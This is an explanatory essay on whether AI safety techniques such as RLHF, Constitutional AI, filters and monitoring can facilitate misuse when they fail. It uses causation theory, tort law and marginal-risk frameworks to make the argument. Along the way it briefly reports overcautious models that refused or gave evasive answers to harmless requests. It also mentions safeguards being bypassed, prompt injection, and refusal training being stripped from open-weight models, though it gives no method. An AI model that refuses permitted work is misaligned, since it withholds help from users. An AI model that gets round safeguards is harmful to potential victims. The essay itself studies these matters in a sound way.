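# Whether AI safety techniques that fail to prevent misuse can facilitate it

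## Safety techniques and the kinds of misuse they are meant to stop

Companies that build large AI models use a range of methods to stop people from causing serious harm with them, but people sometimes get past these methods. Whether a method that fails can also lead to more misuse than not using it depends largely on what the method does to the model and who has the model afterwards.

A safety technique is any method meant to make an AI system behave as intended or refuse harmful requests, including training methods, filters and monitoring. When a developer applies a technique to a particular model to stop misuse, the technique becomes a safeguard. Some techniques do much more than stop misuse. The best known of these is a training procedure that teaches a model to follow instructions and, with different data, to refuse some of them.

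### From raw model to safeguarded model

A language model starts out as a program for predicting text. In a stage called pre-training, its developer gathers an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts the model's parameters (the many billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) until it predicts well how a passage continues. The result is a raw model. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including whatever chemistry, virology and computer security the writing contained. But a raw model is awkward to use. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because exam papers often list one question after another.

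The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company Anthropic used it. The model wrote two replies to the same prompt, and a paid worker marked the better one. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of these judgements. The researchers used the judgements to train a second model, the preference model, to score any reply roughly as a human rater would. They then trained the first model by trial and error, with the preference model's score as the reward, so that it more often gave the kind of reply people preferred.

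The effect of RLHF depends on which replies researchers ask workers to prefer. Anthropic collected two sets of judgements. For the first, workers chose the more helpful reply, and for the second, they wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful replies (red teaming) and chose the more harmless one. Training on the first set alone produces a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse them. Training on both sets produces a model that also declines harmful requests. Such a model, usually with filters added, is a safeguarded model, the kind the public normally uses. Bai and colleagues report that RLHF significantly improved the models' ability to follow instructions, and that the model trained on both sets was significantly more harmless than the helpful-only one.

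The two aims conflict. A model that does what people ask will also do what people with bad intentions ask, so more helpfulness tends to bring more harmfulness, according to the same paper. Training for harmlessness, in turn, makes a model less helpful. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The workers had caused this by rewarding evasion whenever a prompt looked harmful.

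Constitutional AI was Anthropic's attempt to ease that tension and to do without human labels for harm. In their place it puts a short list of written principles, about ten in the original experiments, which the researchers called a constitution. The method has two stages:

1. The researchers give a helpful-only model prompts that invite harm, and it typically complies. They then tell the same model to criticise its reply in the light of a principle picked at random from the list, and to rewrite it. After several rounds of this they train a raw model on the rewritten replies.
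2. The newly trained model writes pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and an AI model picks the reply that better fits a principle. The researchers mix these choices with human judgements about helpfulness, train a preference model on the mixture, and proceed as in RLHF.

Workers who compared the results found the new models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback alone. The new models also tended to explain their objections to a request, while the older ones gave evasive answers.

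Making a harmless model thus involves a helpful-only one. The helpful-only model wrote the first drafts, and human ratings of helpfulness stayed in the training data to the end. Developers still make such models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a helpful-only version without any safeguards, which the company used to test how well the model could run an influence campaign.

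Developers commonly describe the goal of this training as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) distinguish between these three goals. Helpfulness and honesty serve users by giving them what they ask for and telling them the truth. Only harmlessness requires the model to withhold something a user wants, even if it is true. The argument that obedient models invite misuse starts from this difference.

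Newer training methods rely more on written rules. OpenAI trains its models to reason at length before they answer, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this reasoning as a way for the model to apply the company's policies to a request. OpenAI's main measure is the rate of "safe completion", which is how often the model's reply and any actions stay within policy. A model can meet that standard without refusing outright, by helping only with the harmless part of a request.

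### Filters, monitoring and the removal of data

Unlike refusal training, which changes the model itself, a filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model called a classifier, that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI from the time of GPT-4, describes the usual arrangement, in which an input filter looks for requests for dangerous content and an output filter looks for the content itself. Developers train these filters on examples that people have labelled harmful or benign, or have a language model do the judging. Filters can block requests and outputs, but they don't change what the underlying model can do or how readily it complies with harmful requests.

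Monitoring uses much the same tools over a longer period. If one account keeps setting off the filters, the developer can warn its owner, restrict the account or close it. Developers can also reserve a model, or some of its uses, for people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

Data filtering comes much earlier. Before pre-training, the developer removes hazardous text from the training data so that the raw model never learns from it. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, distinguish simple filters, which use lists of forbidden words and blocked websites, from those in which a trained classifier judges each document. Classifiers can remove whole topics. Filtering is the deepest of the controls they survey, because a model cannot reproduce information it never saw unless later training or the user supplies it. It is also the most expensive to change, since the developer has to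 retrain the model from the start. Removing a dangerous ability after the model has learned it would be cheaper, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) conceded in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's strategy, that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to do it, and that it might damage legitimate uses too much.

Pre-training and helpfulness training make a model more useful, both to legitimate users and to people who would misuse it. Harmlessness training, filters, monitoring and the removal of hazardous data mostly limit what users can get from it. RLHF can train a model for either helpfulness or harmlessness, so a claim about "the effect of RLHF on misuse" means little without a description of what the raters rewarded.

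### Who might misuse a model

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm. Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a user causing harm against the developer's wishes. Their definition suits a company planning its own defences, but it leaves out misuse by the developer itself. Misusers differ mainly in how much access they have to the system, which determines the safeguards they have to get past.

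Ordinary users reach a model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. A user who wants a harmful answer therefore has to get past every safeguard the developer has installed. But there are many users, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it close to certain that some people among a large user base will have nefarious purposes. Some companies also let customers retrain a model through the interface, which gives those customers some of the control that a developer has.

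Developers choose the training data, write the principles and instruct the raters. They also hold the helpful-only version and can switch off the filters, so none of the safeguards above constrains them unless they want it to. The same applies to governments that direct developers, even though few of them build leading models. Ball and Hackemann cite Chinese rules from 2023 that require AI services to produce content in line with "socialist core values". They worry about censorship and manipulation, which would use the same techniques described above. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse questions about a massacre in the same way as questions about a bomb.

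The remaining group obtains the model's weights, either by stealing them or by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to copy, run and retrain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat a thief as in effect a developer, which is largely right, though many thieves and downloaders lack the computing power and skill to run and retrain a large model. Filters and monitoring run only if the new holder chooses to run them. Clifford judged the safeguards on such models ineffective because holders can disable the filters and undo the refusal training. Filtering the training data lasts better, because the holder would have to teach the model what it had missed. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that a developer cannot reverse an open release even if severe harm follows. The second update to the *International AI Safety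 Report* (2025), an expert review commissioned by governments, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a company guards today may soon be available to download.

### What makes misuse catastrophic

Misuse is catastrophic when it results in mass casualties or a seizure of power. Most known misuse is far less severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images. These harms are well documented, though nobody has good figures for how common they are.

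Biological and chemical weapons are the main route to mass casualties that developers test for. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Cyberattacks are the other large concern. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

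The seizure of power is a more speculative kind of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a small group controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI better than humans at virtually all intellectual work, could impose a dictatorship or manipulate a population into accepting its rule. The danger is greatest where one group has a near-monopoly on AGI, which a developer or a state is more likely to have than a chatbot subscriber.

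The more severe the harm, the more reliable a safeguard has to be. Clifford reports that OpenAI cut rule-breaking replies from GPT-4 by 82 per cent. That is a large gain against insults or bad medical advice, but the remaining 18 per cent matters more than the reduction when someone wants help with a pandemic weapon, because a single success could be enough to cause the harm.

### Safeguards in use in 2026

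Bengio and colleagues report that several companies strengthened their safeguards during 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Companies commonly combine several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, a strategy security engineers call defence in depth.

Anthropic now sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. According to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a less capable model often answers when a safeguard flags a request to Fable, and the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. OpenAI trains GPT-6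 Astra to resist attempts to get round its refusals and also runs classifiers. The model refuses a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

These measures can hinder honest users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious. They were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and some of the requests they caught were harmless.

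These techniques are also incomplete. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. OpenAI describes Astra as its most robust frontier model yet, but claims only that its classifiers make harmful help much harder to obtain. The 2025 update to the international report estimated that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That estimate is only a rough guide to what a malicious user could manage today, because it is a year old and appears beside results on prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads.

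Fable 5 was offline within weeks of its launch. Someone had found a way past its safeguards, which prompted US export controls. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model had returned with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The figure covers a technique that Anthropic already knew about when it built the classifier.

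## Failing to stop misuse and making it more likely

No AI company has completely stopped people from misusing its models. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that falling short of preventing misuse "does not yet imply" facilitating it, by which they mean making it more likely. They treat facilitation as a separate claim that needs its own argument, and they go on to argue that some safety techniques do facilitate misuse.

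Some simple arithmetic makes the difference clear. The misuse to expect over a given period, such as a year, is the product of three quantities:

expected misuse = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A safeguard fails to prevent misuse if any attempt succeeds while the safeguard is in place. It facilitates misuse only if the whole product is higher with the safeguard than it would have been without it. An investigator can establish failure by finding one successful attempt. Establishing facilitation requires comparing what happened with a hypothetical baseline, and the answer may depend on which baseline the investigator chooses.

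Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 100 attempts a year to get a model's help with a serious crime, and that 4 per cent succeed against a helpful-only model and 3 per cent against a safeguarded one. The safeguard fails three times a year on average but still prevents one crime a year, which reduces total harm if every success causes the same amount. A list of incidents would include the three failures but not the prevented crime, because nobody can tell which of the 97 unsuccessful attempts would have worked against the helpful-only model.

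Three and four are averages, and the number of successes would vary from year to year. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 95 per cent with the safeguard and 98 per cent without it. Because a success is very likely either way, news that someone has got past a safeguard is almost no evidence about whether the safeguard reduces misuse or adds to it.

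With the same numbers and a success rate of 3 per cent, this safeguard would raise expected misuse above that of the helpful-only model if it led to more than 133 attempts a year. This could happen if, for example, the developer offered the model to many more people because of the safeguard. Expected misuse would also be higher if attempts stayed at 100 but each success did over a third more harm.

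The formula works for only one kind of misuse at a time. A filter that stopped hundreds of petty frauds but led to one more successful attack with a weapon would lower the overall rate of successful misuse, but could still raise the expected harm. When a safeguard affects several kinds of misuse, the product has to be calculated for each kind and the results added.

### Safeguards that look like facilitation

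Several kinds of safeguard are easy to confuse with one that facilitates misuse. The table again uses invented numbers, with the harm from one success against the helpful-only model set at 1.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model (the baseline) | 100 | 4% | 1 | 4 |
| Useless safeguard | 100 | 4% | 1 | 4 |
| Partly effective safeguard | 100 | 3% | 1 | 3 |
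| Partly effective safeguard that attracts attempts | 150 | 3% | 1 | 4.5 |
| Partly effective safeguard with worse successes | 100 | 3% | 2 | 6 |

A useless safeguard wastes money and may annoy honest users, but it does not itself change the amount of misuse. It can make misuse more likely only by changing something else, such as how careful other people are. A partly effective safeguard reduces misuse, even if it fails often.

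In the last row, misuse becomes less frequent but more harmful. A training method might make a model refuse more often but also make it more competent when it does not refuse. Successes would fall from four to three, while expected harm would rise by half. If facilitating misuse means making it more likely, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define it, this method does not facilitate misuse. But their main concern is catastrophic misuse, for which the two definitions are closer. If the added competence turns some failed or minor attacks into ones with mass casualties, catastrophic misuse becomes more likely even though misuse in general becomes rarer.

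A dual-use method is one that people can apply to good or bad ends. Many safety techniques are dual-use because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, they are general ways of changing how a model behaves. But a dual-use technique facilitates misuse only if someone actually misuses it, or is likely to, and causes more harm than they would have with whatever they would have used instead.

Under this definition, a lock that a burglar picks has failed to prevent the burglary but has not facilitated it, because the lock made the burglary no more likely than an unlocked door would have. The lock still belongs in a full account of the burglary, since it determined which tools the burglar brought and how long he stood on the step.

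Suppose a householder has ten identical cupboards and puts a heavy padlock on the one with the jewellery in it. The padlock makes that cupboard harder to open, but it also shows a thief which one to try, so a thief who would have left with some crockery may leave with a necklace. Each attempt is less likely to succeed, but each success does more harm, and there may be more attempts. The padlock facilitates theft if the greater harm per success and any extra attempts outweigh the lower chance of success, which we can't judge without some idea of the size of each effect.

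### Causes that make their effects less likely

The picked lock was part of how a burglary happened, but it did not make burglary more likely. Philosophers distinguish between general causation and actual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example of a general claim, and the claim that Jill's heavy smoking caused her own cancer as an example of an actual one. Facilitation is closer to general causation, while an investigation into how a particular attacker got help from a particular model is concerned with actual causation.

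The simplest probabilistic theory of general causation holds that C causes E if E is more likely when C occurs than when it does not (P(E | C) > P(E | not C)). The barometer is a counterexample. A storm is more likely after the mercury falls, but the falling mercury does not cause the storm, because low air pressure causes both. A comparison of AI models could go wrong in the same way. Developers put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, so heavily safeguarded models might be involved in more serious misuse than lightly safeguarded ones, even if the safeguards only reduced misuse.

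For this reason, the definition of facilitation compares the misuse that occurs with the misuse that would have occurred without the technique, instead of comparing models that have the technique with models that don't. The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, in Lewis's theory, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

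Lewis later extended his account to cases involving chance. In one example, a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely the bomb is to explode in the next ten minutes. I turn the dial up, and the bomb explodes. It might have exploded anyway, but the chance would have been much lower, and on Lewis's revised account that is enough to make my act a cause. Similarly, a safety technique can facilitate misuse even if nobody can identify an attack that certainly would not have happened without it. However, Lewis requires the chance to have been *much* lower, while any increase in expected misuse counts as facilitation, even one that may be too small to worry about.

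Actual causes can even lower the chance of their effects. In the encyclopedia's standard example, Billy hits a bottle with 90 per cent of the rocks he throws, and Suzy with 50 per cent of hers. Billy plans to throw only if Suzy doesn't, but there is a 10 per cent chance that he won't follow his plan. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle has an 81 per cent chance of breaking (0.9 × 0.9). If she does, the chance is only 54.5 per cent, because her throw usually replaces Billy's more accurate one. Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and her rock hits the bottle, so her throw caused the bottle to break even though it made that outcome less likely.

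The safeguarded model in the invented example is in Suzy's position. People use it in three crimes a year, and a court might well find that its answers helped to cause each of them. There would have been four crimes a year if people had used the helpful-only model instead.

An act can also make an outcome more likely without causing it. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, Billy's throw raises the chance that it breaks from 50 to 95 per cent. But if his rock misses and hers hits, he did not break it. Similarly, a published training method could make an attack more likely even if it played no part in the attack that eventually takes place. So investigators could trace every known incident to its causes and still not know whether a safety technique had facilitated misuse.

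According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no analysis of actual causation is widely thought to fit all our intuitions. Claims about facilitation don't require one, because they concern the expected amount of misuse, not which event caused a given result.

### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Moral philosophers draw a different line, between doing harm and merely allowing it. Many of them hold that doing harm is harder to justify. Philippa Foot explained the difference by looking at how a person relates to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she distinguished between four relations:

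- *initiating*, or starting the sequence
- *sustaining*, or keeping it going when it would have stopped
- *enabling*, or removing a barrier that would have stopped it
- *forbearing to prevent*, or not stopping it when one could have

Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it. A safeguard that turns out to be too weak does not start a harmful sequence, keep one going or remove anything that would have stopped it. On her scheme, then, the developer's use of a weak safeguard is at most a failure to prevent the harm. Making and releasing the model is a separate act, and the safeguard's failure does not determine how to classify it.

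Philosophers disagree about whether enabling harm counts as doing it or allowing it. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland's *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* examines the question using cases about a cart on a hill. If John pushes the cart and it injures Tom at the bottom, he does harm. If the cart is already rolling and John could put a rock in its way but doesn't, he allows harm. Those two cases are agreed on, but the dispute arises when John removes a rock that is already in the rolling cart's path. Jonathan Bennett and Warren Quinn would say that John harms Tom, because he acted. Foot would say that he merely allows Tom to come to harm, because the cart was already on its way.

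Barry and colleagues think both sides are wrong, and that removing the rock belongs in a third category, enabling harm. A person who does harm performs a relevant action, and an unbroken causal process runs from that action to the injury. A person who enables harm also performs a relevant action, but the process that causes the injury starts elsewhere. When someone allows harm, there is neither a relevant action nor an unbroken process from one to the injury. The last of Barry and colleagues' three experiments measured how much responsibility for compensation people assign. People treated enabling more like doing harm when the enabler was culpable, and more like allowing harm when the enabler was innocent.

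The dispute matters for AI because people remove safeguards as well as build them. A company might switch off its own filter, or a stranger might strip the refusal training out of an open-weight model. On Foot's view, both allow the harm that follows, provided that someone else carries it out. Quinn and Bennett would probably say that both do harm. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, would distinguish the two cases. He holds that withdrawing a barrier merely allows harm only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and it either needed their continued effort or had not yet begun to work. The company's filter works only while the company runs it, so the company would be allowing harm. The stranger would be doing harm, because someone else provided the refusal training.

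The two cases are alike under the definition of facilitation, because removing a barrier facilitates misuse if it raises expected misuse, no matter who put the barrier there. This is not an argument against having used the safety technique in the first place, since only its removal facilitated misuse.

Someone can also do harm without making it any more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an officer in Nazi Germany, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way at the same time. Franz did not make the death any more likely, but he plainly killed the prisoner, and it would be absurd to excuse him. Someone can also make harm certain without doing it, as when the only person able to water a plant lets it die. A developer that did not facilitate misuse may therefore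 still have behaved badly, and one that did may not have done harm in the philosophers' sense.

The distinction between doing and allowing has no settled application to people who design machines. According to Fiona Woollard, who has written at length on the distinction, how it applies depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

### The legal rule on protection that fails

Courts have had to decide the closely related question of whether someone who sets out to protect other people, but does it badly, is liable when a criminal or an accident then injures one of them. Many US courts start from section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law of civil wrongs. The section applies to anyone who undertakes to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary for another person's protection. They are liable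 for physical harm resulting from their failure to take reasonable care if that failure increased the risk of harm, or if the harm happened because the other person relied on the service.

Whether something "increased the risk" depends on the baseline used for comparison. Judge Scirica (1991) had to choose a baseline in *Roger Turbe, Appellant, v. Government of the Virgin Islands*, a case about broken street lights. A man with a machete had attacked Roger Turbe near his home late at night. The lights overhead had been out for some time despite residents' complaints, and Turbe argued that the power authority had increased the risk of crime by leaving the area dark.

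The court disagreed. Scirica reasoned that bad protection always leaves people at greater risk than good protection would, so Turbe's reading would make every careless provider liable. The right comparison was with a street that had never had lights, which would have been just as dark. The case would have been different if a defective light pole had fallen on someone or a badly placed light had blinded a driver, because the lighting itself would then have created the danger.

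This is close to the definition of facilitation, which also compares a poor safeguard with no safeguard rather than with a perfect one. But Scirica used the word differently. When he wrote that the power authority had, at most, "facilitated" the attack, he meant that the authority had failed to prevent it. A lawyer who follows his usage and an AI researcher who follows Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's could agree about the facts and still appear to contradict each other.

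The newer *Restatement (Third)* includes the comparison in the text of its rule on harm to third persons. This rule is the more relevant one for AI misuse because the victims are often not the model's users. It covers carelessness that increases the risk "beyond that which existed without the undertaking", as quoted in the legal blog post *torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014).

Reliance can make a protector liable even when the service does a great deal of good. In the classic case, which Scirica cites, the US Supreme Court held in 1955 that the Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse, but that once it did and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. A captain who expects a light may steer closer to the rocks than one who knows there isn't any.

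New York courts apply a similar test to guards and doormen. A defendant owes a duty if its conduct put the plaintiff in a "more vulnerable position" than if it had done nothing, according to an earlier decision quoted in *Maria Tavarez Bruno Tavarez v. Eleftheria Lelakis*. In a case about a building's entrance, a New York judge acknowledged that a plaintiff might show she had neglected her own precautions because she believed an attendant was always watching the door.

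Liability for a failed safeguard depends heavily on what the injured person knew. A railway that has long kept a watchman at a crossing is negligent towards a driver who knows of him and takes his absence to mean that the line is clear. It is probably not negligent towards a driver who never knew of the watchman, according to a summary of one such case by Casebriefs, a website for law students. Reliance also mattered in a more recent Californian case, in which a drunk woman fell from a wall on an upper floor of a car park whose owner had hired guards partly to stop horseplay. The law firm Severson & Werson explains that hiring the guards did not give the owner a duty to her, because it had not increased the risk and she had not relied on them.

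The guard whom others rely on is also a hard case for the definition of facilitation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 4 per cent of attempted break-ins succeed at a block of flats with no guard. The owner hires one, and the tenants stop locking their doors. Now 1 per cent of attempts succeed when the guard is there and 10 per cent when he is away. If he is away one night in ten, the average is 1.9 per cent, less than half the rate with no guard. If he is away every other night, it is 5.5 per cent, and the tenants would have been safer without him. If he is away one night in three, it is 4 per cent, the same as with no guard.

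The legal rule and the definition give different answers about the guard who misses one night in ten. A tenant who left her door unlocked because of him and was burgled on a night he missed may have a good claim based on reliance, since she is worse off than if the owner had never hired anyone. But the guard has not facilitated burglary, because the building as a whole is safer. Courts consider the position of the person who was hurt, while facilitation depends on the total number of burglaries. Evidence that some people trusted a safeguard too much and suffered for it is therefore not enough to show that the safeguard increased misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention the possibility that unreliable techniques give a false impression of safety, but they set it aside because it depends on different considerations from the more direct effects they discuss.

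Section 323 is also narrower than the definition in that it applies only to people who were careless. A developer could take every reasonable precaution and still facilitate misuse if its safeguard had an effect nobody could have foreseen.

Other legal duties do not depend on increased risk. In *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* (2005), a group of men badly beat a customer in a bar's car park. A guard inside had seen the fight coming and asked the customer to leave but, by the customer's account, did not walk him to his car. The guard who was supposed to keep the car park clear had gone. The California Supreme Court agreed with criticism of an earlier ruling, which had held that a bar takes on a duty to protect its customers simply by employing a guard. It still held that this bar could be liable, because businesses have a special relationship with their customers and owe them some protection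 from foreseeable crime. It did not have to decide whether the guards had made the attack more likely.

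## What a counterfactual claim of facilitation requires

In the street-light case, Judge Scirica could compare the broken lights with working ones or with a street that had never had any. A developer with a new AI model has more alternatives. It can release the model with or without safeguards, release it in a less useful form, or not release it. A claim that a safeguard made misuse more likely means that misuse would have been less likely under one of these alternatives, and nobody can check the claim without knowing which one.

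### The same figure against different baselines

Suppose again that 100 people a year try to get a model's help with a serious crime. On average, 3.0 succeed if the developer has released a safeguarded model and 4.0 if it has released a helpful-only one. Suppose also that 1.5 succeed if it has released a raw model, which is harder to use. If it has released nothing, 1.0 succeed with search engines, books and other companies' models. Each figure counts all successes among the same 100 people, whatever tools they use.

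| Baseline | Expected successes a year | Change with the safeguarded model (3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model released | 4.0 | 1.0 fewer |
| Raw model released | 1.5 | 1.5 more |
| No model released | 1.0 | 2.0 more |

The safeguarded and helpful-only models differ only in refusal training and filters, so the safeguard accounts for the whole reduction of 1.0.

Training the raw model to follow instructions raises expected successes from 1.5 to 4.0 a year, and refusal training then lowers them to 3.0. A critic could fairly conclude that the training as a whole facilitates misuse, and might attribute this to RLHF, since developers use RLHF for both purposes. But that is no reason for the developer to drop the refusal training, because doing so would add one expected crime a year.

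The comparison with no release also includes the effect of making the underlying model available. Releasing it in raw form adds 0.5 successes, instruction training adds 2.5, and the safeguard removes 1.0, for a net increase of 2.0. This increase is due to the release, and the safeguard contributed to it only if the developer would have withheld the model without a safeguard.

Even these shares depend on the order of the steps. A filter that stops one success in four prevents 1.0 successes a year on the helpful-only model but less than 0.4 on the raw model, because the raw model leads to fewer successes.

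### Marginal risk

Researchers who argued about open-weight models had the same problem. Some pointed to what the models could do, and others to what people could already do without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that both sides estimate marginal risk, the extra risk that an open model brings compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other reference point. For example, an open model might give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but such information is also available on the internet.

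Their framework has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and the people behind it, the risk that exists without open models, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily defenders could respond, and the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right but does not on its own show an increase in risk.

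They also applied the framework to two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged the marginal risk from fake intimate images to be considerable, because people had adapted open models to depict particular victims, and non-experts could then easily use the adapted models. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, so an analyst would have to redo it for a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

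Kapoor and colleagues assessed the release of models, but the same subtraction works for safeguards. They warn against assuming that a closed release is safe when comparing it with an open one, since its safeguards can fail too. Likewise, a critic who compares a safeguarded model with no release should not assume that there would be no misuse without the model.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a comparison made at release can go out of date as people retrain the model, and most evaluations still do not systematically compare open-weight models with a baseline.

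### A baseline that rises with each release

Some older industries set fixed limits on risk. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk instead, and they measure it against very different baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that this approach is attractive because catastrophes are too rare to estimate their absolute probability well, but a comparison may still be possible.

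Comparing a new model with the latest ones on the market has a serious weakness, however, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.5 expected successes a year to what existing tools make possible. Starting from 1.0, ten successive releases could each comply and bring the total to 6.0, because each release raises the baseline for the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and recommends that developers say whether their baseline includes modern AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the problem "risk creep", but notes that a fixed baseline could hold one developer back while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

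David Krueger's post *Marginal risk is BS* makes the objection more bluntly. A developer whose next step looks too risky can pass the test by taking several smaller steps, and ten developers who each add 1 per cent of risk a month together add 10 per cent. Krueger compares them to a laboratory whose carelessness creates a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, which nobody would excuse on the grounds that another laboratory was just as careless.

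The leading developers use both fixed and rising baselines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a fixed baseline, comparing a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons to the tools that people had in 2021. For help with new weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, which is also a fixed baseline.

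But both companies also consider their rivals when deciding how much protection to provide. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the competitor.

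Anthropic has dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says it is better for the company to be honest about this than to make a promise it would not keep, but expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

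By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found that at least six of thirteen developers' safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. They accept that the reasoning behind these references is intuitive, since strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. But a company can rarely verify how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it, and if every company follows the same reasoning, the least responsible one sets the standard for all.

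The counterfactual test gives strange results when several parties each do enough to cause the same harm. Williams and colleagues describe Meta's 2025 framework as saying that a model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would reach the threshold.

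Williams and colleagues give the analogy of a worker who has spent time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that protecting the worker would have changed nothing, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Under the definition of facilitation, no single owner's negligence made the cancer more likely, but their combined negligence made it certain.

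So marginal comparisons can be true despite the objection to a rising baseline. A developer may be right that its model adds only 0.5 successes a year to what people could already do, but whether the release is acceptable also depends on the total number of successes.

### The parts of a complete argument

A complete argument that a safety technique facilitates catastrophic misuse has six parts, and it can fail at any of them.

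1. It names a baseline and keeps to it. A critic who shows that a safeguarded chatbot is more dangerous than a raw model, and then calls for an end to refusal training, has changed baselines halfway through.
2. It takes account of what else would change. A model that follows instructions better helps criminals find flaws in software, but it also helps the software's makers find and fix them. An analyst who gives the new model only to the criminals will overestimate the damage, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include the defenders' response among their six steps.
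3. It traces a causal path from the technique to the misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss a shortcut by Friederich, who argues that a fully aligned AGI is open to misuse because, by definition, it tries to do whatever its operators want. They reply that the meaning of "aligned" cannot settle the matter. An AGI could be aligned with everyone whose interests count, in which case nobody would be left out for it to harm. They look instead for actual routes, through users who persuade a model to help them and developers who train one to serve their own ends. The people on the route also need the right access. A method that alters a model's internal workings is no use to a subscriber who has only a chat window.
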